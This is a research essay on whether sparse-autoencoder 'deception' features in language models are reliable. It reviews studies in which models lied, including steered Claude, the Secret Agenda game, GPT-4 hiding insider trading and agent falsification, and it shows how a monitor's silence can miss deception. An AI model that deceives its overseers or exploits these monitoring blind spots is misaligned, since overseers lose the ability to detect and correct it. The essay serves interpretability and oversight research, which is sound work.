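When Templeton and colleagues fixed their secrecy feature at five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote out a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. The feature can therefore push the model towards lying. But it never came near that value in ordinary text, so the experiment gives little evidence about its usual role.

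The passages that most strongly activate the feature include descriptions of covert operations, anonymous donations and secret court orders. A larger dictionary might have a separate feature for each, and perhaps only one of them would lead to lying. The experimental result would still hold after such a split, because adding the original direction would have the same effect, but we could no longer conclude that Claude represents secrecy as one thing and that this produces the lie.

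Another feature is labelled "treacherous turns", an AI safety term for an AI that cooperates until it is powerful enough to stop. The passages shown for the feature are about more ordinary betrayals, such as a company that fills its platform with advertising once it dominates the market. A reader who saw only the label might think the feature was specifically about AI.

Templeton and colleagues also asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed that it had, though a language model can't do this on request. Just before the reply, a feature labelled "internal conflicts and dilemmas" was active. When the researchers fixed this feature at twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Strengthening a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

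The "internal conflicts" feature might have fired only because the instruction was impossible to follow, not because Claude felt conflicted about lying. The features closest to it form several loose groups, including one about balancing trade-offs and another about emotional struggle and guilt, and the feature may combine these. The intervention can't show which explanation is right, since a feature with a different label had much the same effect.

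Absorption would matter a great deal for a monitor that relied on the "internal conflicts" feature becoming active, but less for this intervention, because the researchers set the feature's value themselves, whether or not it was already active.

Some evidence suggests that the SAE's directions are better than ones a researcher could easily construct. In a few cases, Templeton and colleagues constructed a direction from the same examples they had used to find a feature, by subtracting the model's activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. In most cases, steering with this direction didn't have the expected effect, even where steering with the feature did. They caution that this comparison used very few examples and may not hold with more.

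Templeton and colleagues' claims about how Claude represents itself depend more heavily on labels. They asked Claude questions such as "What is it like to be you?" and discarded features that also fired on a question about the weather. The remaining features had labels about ghosts and souls, being trapped, and AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They suggested that Claude's representation of its own persona draws on common tropes about AI, but warned that this doesn't imply consciousness or malicious goals.

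Some of these tropes may have come from the dictionary, whose training text contained no conversations in Claude's chat format. If the dictionary therefore lacked a feature for "the assistant in this conversation", features learned from stories about robots might have fired instead.

Templeton and colleagues wrote that some results might change if an SAE grouped detailed concepts about AI or dishonesty differently, although they had seen no evidence of this. They also said that their work did not show that any feature was useful for safety.

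### Planned rhymes and groups made by hand

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and injected one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the predicted last word only when they intervened at the newline.

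The original researchers repeated the injection on a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a later test of the planning claim on open models, cites this figure and notes that the original study gives no numerical steering strength. It also treats the early presence of planned-word features as part of what makes the result evidence of planning.

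Many of the study's interventions act on a *supernode*, a set of features that the researchers grouped by hand for their related meanings and similar roles on a given prompt. Grouping can largely undo the effects of splitting. If the dictionary has three features for "rabbit", all three can go into one group.

In another experiment, Claude answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed a group of Texas features and activated a group of California features taken from a different prompt, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This supports the claim that Claude works out the state as an intermediate step, even if another dictionary would have divided "Texas" into more or fewer features.

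The drawback is that someone has to decide which features belong together. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the interventions' effects, so they could not have selected features to fit the results. But people can group only the features they recognise as related. Someone grouping the features for words that start with S, for example, could easily leave out the "short" feature described earlier.

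The planning result is less vulnerable to bad labels than the results on deception. If a feature stands for the planned word "green", injecting it should make the line end in "green", and anyone can check whether it does. A "deception" feature is harder to check because no single word in the output would confirm it.

The study is much weaker evidence about when Claude *doesn't* plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say Claude may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words. They also describe their published cases as successes, and say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

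*Where's the Plan?* (2026) provides independent support without using a dictionary. It trained probes on the activations of open models as they completed 1,000 couplets, with another 200 for validation. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models tested, probes at the newline were more accurate than probes at the first position of the second line, as expected if the model prepares a rhyme at the newline. The smaller models in those families showed no clear difference. Probes show that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so they complement the injection experiment.

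*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoder features to study open models and finds, by contrast, that they start the second line with little planning. Features for "near the end of a line" become active later and lead the model to look back for the rhyme. The difference may be due to model size, or the transcoders may have missed the planned words. The evidence for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku is fairly good, but it doesn't establish that language models in general write couplets this way.

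### Are denials of consciousness role-play?

Berg and colleagues gave Llama a prompt that told it to keep focusing on its own focus, then asked whether it was conscious. In each trial, they suppressed or amplified a random two to four of six features with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty". The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed the features and in 16% when they amplified them. Each of the six features had a similar effect when steered alone.

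They had expected that if the claims were role-play, amplifying the features would make the claims more common. The opposite happened, so they suggested that the *denials* might be role-play. They do not claim that current models are conscious. They accept that training models to deny consciousness could have affected the result, and that a model might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play.

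Using six features reduces the risk that one bad label explains the result. But they are not six independent tests, because they all come from one dictionary and may have overlapping directions. The single-feature steering runs used ten random seeds per setting, which varied the generated text but not the dictionary.

The finding that these directions affect the answers would still hold if the features had split or been absorbed, but the conclusion about role-play would not, because it depends on what the directions represent. For example, if the feature labelled "Acts of deception and dishonesty" mostly activated on descriptions of other people's lies, suppressing it would be a poor test of whether Llama is honest about itself.

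The sample answers suggest another explanation, which is that amplifying the features might simply make the model write *about* deception. If asked whether it is conscious, it could then say that its consciousness is fake. With the features amplified, one answer described the model as a machine "designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and another called its words a fabrication.

Some other results weaken this explanation. Berg and colleagues applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, so the effect extends beyond talk of consciousness. However, this comparison doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful than it is without steering.

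Steering the features didn't produce claims of consciousness after three other starting prompts. It also had little effect on answers about violence, sex and other topics that safety training discourages, which counts against the idea that suppression merely weakens that training. These controls changed the prompt or the topic, but steering unrelated features with equal strength would test the labels more directly.

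### Features that change when a model is told to lie

Long and colleagues asked models whether statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" were true. Each prompt told the model to be honest, told it to be deceptive, or gave no instruction about honesty. On simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B was 97% accurate with the honest prompt and 10% accurate with the deceptive one.

For statements about cities, the features' average values were similar under the honest and neutral prompts, while those under the deceptive prompt differed sharply from the honest ones around layers 10 to 15. This finding doesn't depend on the features' labels. If a feature split, the size of the measured difference might change, but the underlying activations would still differ.

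Long and colleagues' stronger claim is that a few features that "flip" between the honest and deceptive prompts define a compact "honesty subspace". Absorption or splitting could change which features appear to flip. A feature might also respond to the instruction instead of the lie, because only the deceptive prompt contains words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly". Without an intervention, it is hard to tell whether the model uses these features to produce false answers. Long and colleagues similarly say that their probes can't prove how the model turns a correct judgement into a wrong answer.

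### When a coffee feature fires on coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested how often such problems arise with concepts that are easier to check. They tried to reproduce Templeton and colleagues' main results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. The language model o4-mini had written the feature labels.

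The basic results held up. A coffee feature in layer 18 fired on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model named coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink. Features for sadness and for hypothetical statements also behaved as their labels suggested.

A feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it fired on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it had written "coffin". The label was wrong, but the intervention still confirmed that the feature affects words containing "coff" whatever their meaning.

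An intervention tests a feature's label only if some of the prompts distinguish that label from other explanations. If a "coffee" feature were tested only on sentences about drinks, suppressing it would probably remove the word "coffee" and seem to confirm the label. For a "deception" feature, the prompts could include both honest discussions of fraud and lies that contain no words about lying.

Similar labels also didn't reliably show how features differed. Layer 18 had five features related to coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to match each label and measured how strongly each feature responded to each list. Only two of the five lists produced the strongest response in the feature they were written for. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone. Anyone who chooses deception features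 by their labels faces the same problem, but the mistakes are harder to notice.

Steering sometimes had unexpected effects too. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at a strength of 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at a strength of 5 but tea at 6 and 8. Ronge and colleagues also quote a warning from Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic that steering a feature related to discrimination may affect discrimination in an unpredictable direction. This is a particular problem for Berg and colleagues' conclusion, which depends on the direction of the effect.

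Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test a representative sample of features, so their examples don't show how common these failures are. Their dictionaries were also far smaller than Anthropic's, and Anthropic's labels may be better. In some cases, they couldn't tell whether the feature, its label or the steering was at fault. They argue that even a few easily found failures are worrying if people want to use the method for safety.

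They recommend putting less effort into working out what features represent and more into predicting and controlling the effects of changing them. They compare this to drug testing, where regulators require evidence of a drug's effects but not a full account of how it works. This approach would suit someone trying to make a model lie less often, but it would not be enough to tell whether a model is lying now, because that requires knowing what an active feature represents.

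## What does it show when a "deception" feature stays silent?

Someone monitoring a "deception" feature will usually find it inactive. They can conclude from this that the model was not deceiving anyone only if the feature would probably have fired had the model been deceptive. The feature's label doesn't support that assumption, because it describes only passages where the feature did fire.

### How much silence can tell us

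Two rates determine how much we can learn from an inactive feature. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of deceptive cases on which it fires (another name for recall), and its false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of honest cases on which it fires. If $p$ is the probability of deception before anyone looks at the feature, Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains when the feature is silent:

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

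Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are deceptive and that the feature fires on 2% of honest answers. If it fires on 95% of deceptive answers, silence lowers the probability of deception from 10% to about 0.6%. If it fires on only 40% of them, silence lowers the probability to about 6.4%, so most of the original risk remains.

These two features differ much less when they fire. The probability of deception then rises to 84% for the more sensitive feature and 69% for the other. Firing can therefore be useful evidence of deception even if silence is only weak evidence that deception is absent. Someone who checks only the cases where the feature fires won't notice this weakness.

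Splitting and absorption can turn the first feature into the second. If the "deception" feature activates on 95 of 100 deceptive answers, splitting in a larger dictionary might move 35 of them to a new feature for half-truths, and a "phishing" feature might absorb another 20. The "deception" feature would then activate on only 40. Those 40 answers are as deceptive as before, so nothing in them would lead a labelling model to change the label, but the risk that an answer is deceptive when the feature is silent would be about ten times higher.

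A missing feature can be worse. If the dictionary has no feature for the kind of deception in question, the "deception" feature may fire on that deception no more often than on honest text, in which case its silence leaves the probability of deception at 10%.

Monitoring more conversations may not help much either. Suppose a model deceives in all of ten conversations or in none, and the feature with 40% sensitivity stays silent throughout. If the feature missed deception at random, the probability of deception would fall from 10% to below 0.1%. But absorption and missing features cause systematic misses. If the model always deceives in the same way, and the feature always detects 40% of the possible ways and never the rest, the probability is still about 7.5% after ten conversations.

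### The Secret Agenda game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tested labelled features on lies that are easy to identify. It adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which three Liberals face a Fascist and a Fascist Leader whose identities are secret. The Fascists win if the players elect the Leader president within ten rounds.

Each model received a prewritten transcript that put it in the sixth round as the Leader and a candidate for president. Two players asked which side the model was on. The rules forbade lying in speeches, but nobody enforced them, and a new president could pardon a liar. The model then wrote its speech, in which it could admit its role and probably lose, or lie and perhaps win.

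All 38 models lied at least once. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, lying in 2 of 10 trials. Political language can't fully explain the lying, because all six models that played a version with Snails and Slugs also lied at least once.

To look inside a model, DeLeeuw and colleagues searched the labels of a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". Four of the features they found were inactive during most of the lies:

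- 14971, "deception and betrayal"
- 1741, "falsehoods in political speech"
- 6442, "deception and manipulation"
- 10248, "misinformation in news contexts"

Only feature 5665, which concerns secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. The other four were also mostly silent on selected answers from an earlier study by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of insider information from its managers.

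These results suggest low sensitivity, but they don't provide a value for $s$ or $f$, because DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how often each feature fired on lies or compare those lies with honest speeches in the same game. Feature 5665 may have fired because the game is full of secrets, whether or not the model was lying. The insider-trading answers are even harder to interpret because GPT-4 wrote them, so silence in Gemma's features is no evidence about what GPT-4 represented when it lied.

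In the second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues steered more than 100 features from Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, with labels related to deception, identity and hidden agendas. They adjusted the features between −1, which they describe as complete suppression, and +1, the maximum. The model, playing the leader of the Slugs, kept claiming to be a Snail. It lied with "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at either extreme. By contrast, adjusting a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

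There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie but made the text much less coherent. Maximizing "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced admissions of guilt that read like public apologies. Maximizing "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. Changing identity features often made the model only repeat phrases such as "I am".

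If a feature was already inactive while the model lied, suppressing it would change nothing, so the failure to stop the lie is not independent evidence that the labels are wrong. Berg and colleagues steered similarly labelled features in the same model, also using a Goodfire SAE, and this strongly affected claims of consciousness and answers to TruthfulQA. Features with such labels can therefore affect some answers without controlling this lie.

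### What the insider-trading test measured

DeLeeuw and colleagues contrast the game with a third experiment, in which they did not use feature labels at first. They wrote 149 prompts based on the insider-trading scenario and sorted the answers of a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model into three groups: those that made the illegal trade, those that found it but didn't carry it out, and all others, which they called refusals. They compared average feature values between the trades and the refusals, using one SAE for an 8-billion-parameter model and another for a 70-billion-parameter model. In two-dimensional plots of the features, the two groups formed visibly separate clusters.

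They conclude that SAEs may work better for compliance in a structured setting than for deception in a social game. But the structured experiment compared making a trade with refusing to make it, and a model can do either without lying. The features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These features may only have been responding to text about carrying out a trade. The plots also don't show how well the features would classify new answers.

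DeLeeuw and colleagues describe all their results as preliminary. They had no budget for computing, ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, and lost some records when a hosting service closed. They also prompted models to play ruthlessly to win, so the study can't show how often models would lie without that instruction. It does include examples of features with apparently relevant labels staying inactive during plain falsehoods, which is enough to reject the assumption that these features always fire when a model lies.

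### Why the features may have stayed silent

Deception features may stay silent because their labels are wrong or too broad. A feature labelled "falsehoods in political speech" may respond to journalists' accounts of politicians' lies. A first-person claim to be a Liberal contains none of the vocabulary of those accounts, and out of context it looks honest.

The dictionary may also have no feature for this kind of lie, or may divide it among features whose labels don't mention deception. That would not be surprising with only about 16,000 features. The relevant information might also be in a different layer from the one the dictionary was trained on.

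A third explanation is that the model doesn't represent its move as deception, in which case a "deception" feature should stay silent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that many test cases have this problem. They focus on *strategic* deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. An actor who speaks a villain's lines says false things without trying to fool the audience, and a model that plays a role may be doing something similar.

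One of their examples comes from MASK, a test of honesty. The prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility who has to tell the president whether anyone has breached it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance but surrounded it with descriptions of its own posture and racing pulse, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked who was most likely to write prompts like this, the model often guessed an AI safety researcher.

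The model may also believe what it says. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. A test that counted "I am Qwen" as a lie could therefore be measuring a change of belief.

Secret Agenda is open to the role-play objection because the prompt assigns a role in a game where deception is normal. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning during the game that it could lie because the system couldn't check its claim. This is some evidence against the objection, but it shows only that Gemini recognised the statement as a lie within the game, and it is weak evidence about Gemma 2, the model whose features stayed silent.

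Smith, Chughtai and Nanda suggest testing such explanations by changing the scenario. In Secret Agenda, for example, the transcript could establish that every player already knows who the Leader is. A model that lies to create a false belief would then have little reason to lie, but one that has only learned to deny being the villain might still deny it.

Even real strategic deception might not involve a "deception" feature. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda compare it to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each one by searching through possible continuations, without representing "discovered attack" anywhere, though an opponent could still recognise the pattern. If a model's deception worked like this, a larger dictionary would not reveal a "deception" feature.

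### Do full activations reveal more lies?

If the dictionary were the main problem, a probe that reads the model's full activations should detect many more lies than one that reads its SAE features. Moustafa, Feser and Mai compared the two in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026), using layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 features. They trained both kinds of probe on the same 1,000 examples, drawn from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie.

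They also estimated how well a probe could do with examples of the right kind. For this upper bound, they asked the model whether its last answer had been deceptive, trained a new probe on activations at that point for half of each test set, and tested it on the other half. These are the AUROC scores for simple linear probes, where 0.5 is chance:

| What the model lies about | Activations | SAE features | Upper bound, activations | Upper bound, SAE features |
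|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The two kinds of probe performed about equally, and mostly poorly, so the dictionary doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The bigger problem is that probes trained on one kind of lie often fail to detect another. The upper bounds suggest that useful information is available in most cases, but they are optimistic because the probes behind them saw examples from the test set and used activations from a different point in the conversation.

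In the last row, both scores are well below chance, so the probes tended to rate lies as more honest than truthful answers. Moustafa and colleagues note that the same reversal appeared in the original benchmark with another model. At the default threshold, the SAE probe caught only 13% of these lies. If a detector fires less often on lies than on honest answers, its silence makes deception slightly more likely.

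High sensitivity alone can also mislead, because a probe that labeled every answer a lie would catch 100% of the lies. The SAE probe caught 86% of the lies about identity, but its AUROC of 0.67 means it often failed to distinguish lies from honest answers.

The study tested SAE features at only one layer and reports no significance tests. In a separate experiment on a Mistral model, moving a linear probe from an early layer to a later one raised its score on identity lies from 0.76 to 0.84 but lowered its score on the multiple-choice lies from 0.64 to 0.31. A different layer might therefore have changed the Gemma results. Moustafa and colleagues also didn't test individual features with "deception" labels, so their scores can't fill the gap left by the Secret Agenda study.

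### Measuring what the feature misses

Silence becomes informative once someone has measured the feature's sensitivity. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) do this without labels. They collect 15 passages that activate a feature, ask a language model to write ten similar ones, and count how many of the new passages also activate it.

They applied the method to a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million features. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The failures don't seem to come from badly written passages. Human raters judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did.

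Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those of about a million. These averages exclude rare features and features that stopped firing on shortened versions of their example passages. The two filters removed 79% of features in the largest dictionaries.

This method would probably overestimate the sensitivity of a "deception" feature. It can find scattered exceptions, such as the word "short" for a feature that detects words starting with S. But if a feature never fires on phishing emails, its example passages contain none, and the language model is unlikely to write any. Finding such a gap requires known cases of deception chosen independently of the feature.

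The test cases have to cover each kind of deception the monitor is supposed to catch. In a test of 59 randomly chosen cases, a feature would have to fire on all of them to show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 95%. Passing that test on lies about identity would not show how well the feature detects deception about insider trading.

A test should also include honest cases that resemble the deceptive ones. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes examples from Among Us, a game in which Impostors hide among Crewmates. It labels separately whether a player has a deceptive role and whether the player's statement is false. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers had models replay some situations with an instruction to state a particular falsehood. The examples therefore cover all four combinations of role and truthfulness, which makes it possible to check whether a detector responds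 to the lie or only to the role.

However, these examples exclude statements that mislead without being false. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied 1,100 games of Among Us between language models and found that the deception was mostly equivocation rather than outright lies. A feature could activate on every false statement in such a game and still miss most of the deception.

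### Groups of features and probes

Watching several features can raise sensitivity. If three features each fire on 40% of deceptive answers and miss cases independently, at least one fires on 78%. If each has a false-alarm rate of 2%, the group's rate is about 6%. Silence from all three then lowers the probability of deception from 10% to about 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for one feature. If absorption caused the misses, a group that includes the absorbing feature could do better, because that feature fires exactly where the general one fails. But the user has to find that feature, and its label may not mention deception.

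Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, found a useful group of features by tracing the connections between them. They told Qwen3-4B to keep a code word secret, then had a user ask for it. They counted an answer as deceptive if the model withheld the word. They identified 112 features that could change the outcome and focused on the ten that appeared most often. Steering these ten downwards made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it.

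Steering them upwards was less reliable. It made the model withhold the code word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but reveal the word in half the cases where it had withheld it. The two most connected features were labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information". As in Secret Agenda, the labels that seemed to matter were about secrecy. However, keeping a code word secret on request is hardly deception in the usual sense, and Lim, Leow and Chia tested only one small model and one steering strength.

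A probe can serve as a further check, since probes beat single SAE features in *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025), a study of 500 concepts. The SAE features did worse partly because of how they were chosen. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an average AUROC on that benchmark of 0.755 for features paired with concepts in advance and 0.911 for features selected using labelled examples. So even someone who wants to use a single feature should choose it by testing it on known cases, not by searching the labels.

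If a probe fires while the "deception" feature is silent, the feature may have missed something. If both are silent, how reassuring that is depends on the probe's sensitivity. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents that had an excellent AUROC of 0.979. But at a 2% false-alarm rate, it caught only 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. If these rates applied to the earlier example, the probe's silence would lower the probability of deception from 10% to 4.7% at the 2% false-alarm rate, and to 8.3% at the 1% rate. The probe also used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts from a different model, Gemini, so these figures don't show how well a probe would work on the deceptive model's own activations.

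A probe's user can lower its threshold to catch more cases, but this also produces more false alarms. Training sets the threshold below which an SAE feature outputs zero, and does so to reduce the reconstruction loss. A user who wants a more sensitive detector could read the encoder's value before the function $\sigma$ sets it to zero, and choose a threshold using known cases of deception.

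## Which tests would show that a feature belongs to the model?

Testing a feature on known cases of deception can show how well it detects deception, but not whether it matches something the model itself encodes, because a detector can be accurate even if its boundaries come from the dictionary. Scientists in other fields often distinguish real objects from products of their instruments by looking for the same object in several independent ways. Philosophers of science call agreement between such methods *robustness*.

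### Agreement between independent methods

A classic example is the physicist Jean Perrin's argument for atoms. Several different experiments gave similar values for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. Their agreement would be a strange coincidence if molecules didn't exist.

Wimsatt (1981) turned this reasoning into a general method in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio et al., 2012). Researchers detect, measure or derive something in several independent ways and look for what stays the same. They work out how far the agreement extends and try to explain where it fails. Wimsatt thought scientists use such agreement to separate the real from the illusory.

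He argues that if each of $m$ independent methods has a probability $p$ of being wrong, the probability that they are all wrong is $p^m$. For three methods that are each wrong 20% of the time, this is under 1%. But if a conclusion depends on $m$ steps that all have to be right, the probability of success is only $(1-p)^m$. A claim about a labelled feature often depends on the SAE, the label and a steering experiment all being sound. If each has an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that all three are is only about 51%.

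Wimsatt took the word "robust" from the biologist Richard Levins, who had used it in 1966 for results in population biology. Every model of a population contains false simplifications. Levins argued that if models with different, independent simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of them.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised this argument in 1993. Eronen's *Robustness and Reality* explains the main objection, which is that a modeller can produce this kind of agreement without making any observations, so it is hard to see how the agreement could confirm anything. The models may also share a false assumption. Eronen replies that the objection applies to deriving one result from several models, but not to detecting one thing with several instruments, because each instrument supplies new evidence.

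James Woodward's 2006 survey distinguishes four kinds of robustness. An inference is robust if the same data support it under different assumptions, and a derivation is robust if different models imply the same result. A measurement is robust if different procedures agree on it, and a causal relationship is robust if it continues to hold when circumstances change. Woodward warned that a reason for valuing one kind may not apply to another.

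Agreement between dictionaries is mostly robustness of inference, because researchers who retrain an SAE with a new seed or size are analysing the same model's activations under slightly different assumptions. Orzack and Sober's objection therefore applies to some extent. A probe trained on newly labelled examples, or an experiment that changes the model's activations, adds evidence that another dictionary can't provide.

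### What independence requires

Two methods can be independent even if their results are correlated. A mercury thermometer and a radiation thermometer should give similar readings, since both measure temperature. They count as independent because they work on different physical principles, so a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other. Eronen finds no fully satisfactory definition of independence, but he suggests that independent methods must at least share no doubtful assumptions.

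SAEs share several sources of error. They treat an activation as a sum of a few fixed directions, minimise similar losses and often learn from the same text. Suppose a feature has a 20% chance of being misleading, with 15 percentage points due to causes that all SAEs share and 5 due to accidents of a single run. If five runs all find the feature, the chance that it misleads in all five is still about 15%, and more runs with new seeds would not lower it further. If the errors were entirely independent, that chance would be 0.03%. A single probe that is wrong 20% of the time for unrelated reasons would lower the 15% to 3%.

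Wimsatt called agreement that rests on a hidden dependence "illusory robustness". For example, makers of IQ tests partly chose questions for new tests by checking that the results agreed with older tests, so that agreement is less impressive than it looks. Paulo and Belrose reported that the Gemma Scope dictionaries all share one seed, so agreement among them may not even rule out that a feature is an accident of the starting weights.

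Adding methods also helps only if each method is right more often than not, a point Eronen credits to Brett Calcott. The probes that Moustafa and colleagues tested would fail this requirement on the lies where they scored below chance.

Some philosophers doubt that agreement deserves so much weight. Robert Hudson argues that in several famous cases scientists relied on one sufficiently reliable process, not on agreement between many. Jacob Stegenga points out that different kinds of evidence often conflict and that it is unclear how to weigh them. Hudson's argument works well for first letters, where a probe tested against known answers is better evidence than agreement between a dozen dictionaries. For deception, nobody has a method that reliable, so researchers have to combine imperfect methods and face Stegenga's problem when the results conflict.

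### An order for the tests

The tests below start with small changes to the SAE's training and move towards methods that share fewer of its assumptions:

| What researchers change | Error the test can expose | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The feature is an accident of the starting weights | Anything the loss rewards, such as absorption |
| Sample of training text | The feature depends on particular passages | A bias in the whole source, such as a lack of conversations |
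| Dictionary size | The feature is a blend or fragment found at only one size | A compound that appears at every size tested |
| L0 | The feature mixes properties because too few features can be active | Mixing that persists at every L0 tested |
| SAE design | One type of encoder creates the feature's boundary | The shared assumption of a sparse sum of directions |
| Method, such as using a probe | The feature depends on the SAE's training objective | A pattern that merely accompanies the concept in the labelled examples |
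| The model's activations, by intervention | The model encodes the information but doesn't use it | Nearby directions that have the same effect |

Researchers don't need to define the concept for tests that only retrain the SAE. To train a probe, they need labelled examples, so the result depends on how they define deception or planning. They also need to choose those examples independently of the feature. If they train a probe on passages where a "deception" feature fires, the probe will probably agree with the feature even if the label is wrong.

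A feature can pass several of these tests for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many regions at once.

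The paper recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. In its example, a probe on an untrained language model predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive. Even random weights preserve some information about the words in the text. If a "planning" feature has an equally good counterpart in an untrained network, the feature is not evidence that the trained model has learned to plan.

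### Direction, subspace, inputs or effect

A feature can stay the same in one respect and change in another, so researchers need to decide what a test should require to stay the same. If a model represents the time of day as a circle, retraining the autoencoder may change the directions it finds but not the plane that contains the circle. With absorption, a general feature may keep its direction but fire on different inputs. Two features may also fire on the same inputs but have different effects on the model's output.

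The right test depends on what is being claimed about the feature. For monitoring, a feature or group of features must fire on the same cases after the autoencoder is retrained, even if its exact direction changes. Showing that the model uses a property requires a stable causal effect. The same individual direction has to reappear only if the claim is that the feature is one of the parts into which the model's representations divide.

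Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) report in *PHYSSAE* that causal effects can be stable even when features are not. They studied physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve an equation such as the one for heat flow. Each network received a position $x$ and a time $t$ and predicted the solution at that point. They trained three networks for each of six problems, and three SAEs with 512 features on each network.

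The features changed almost completely between SAEs that differed only in their random seed. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine similarity was 0.35, and only 1.5% of features reached 0.7. For comparison, a random direction in the 128-dimensional activation space would have a similarity of about 0.27 to the nearest of 512 random directions.

Patil and colleagues then removed individual features from the activations and recorded where the output changed. To measure how localised the effect was, they found the smallest share of the space-time grid that contained 80% of the change. For heat flow, this share averaged 17%, compared with 70% for principal component analysis, a standard method that isn't designed to find sparse features. They concluded that this localisation belongs to the network and not to any particular dictionary.

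Their evidence doesn't establish this. They report stability across different *networks*, not across SAEs trained on the same network, and the procedure they describe uses only the first SAE for the interventions. They also intervened just before the output, where the network only takes a weighted sum. If feature $k$ has value $z_k(x,t)$ and direction $d_k$, removing it changes the output by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\,(W_{\text{out}}\,d_k)$$

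where $W_{\text{out}}$ contains the output weights. The part in brackets is the same at every point, so the map of the feature's effect is simply the map of where it fires, multiplied by a constant. A feature that is zero at most points will naturally have a more localised effect than a component that is active everywhere.

Other figures are no more convincing. Patil and colleagues write that localisation varied by less than 0.05 between networks for four of the six problems, but their main results list spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, apparently because these spreads also include differences between concepts. They also compared features that tracked a physical quantity with other features of similar average strength. By their own definition of the score, the features that tracked the quantity had *less* localised effects in four of the six problems, although Patil and colleagues present the same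 numbers as favourable.

A direct test would take the feature that best tracks a given quantity in each of the three SAEs for one network, remove each in turn, and compare the resulting changes. The comparison would be more informative in a middle layer of a language model, because later layers transform the change before it reaches the output. It remains a reasonable hypothesis that the effects are stable even though the features are unstable, but this study hasn't confirmed it.

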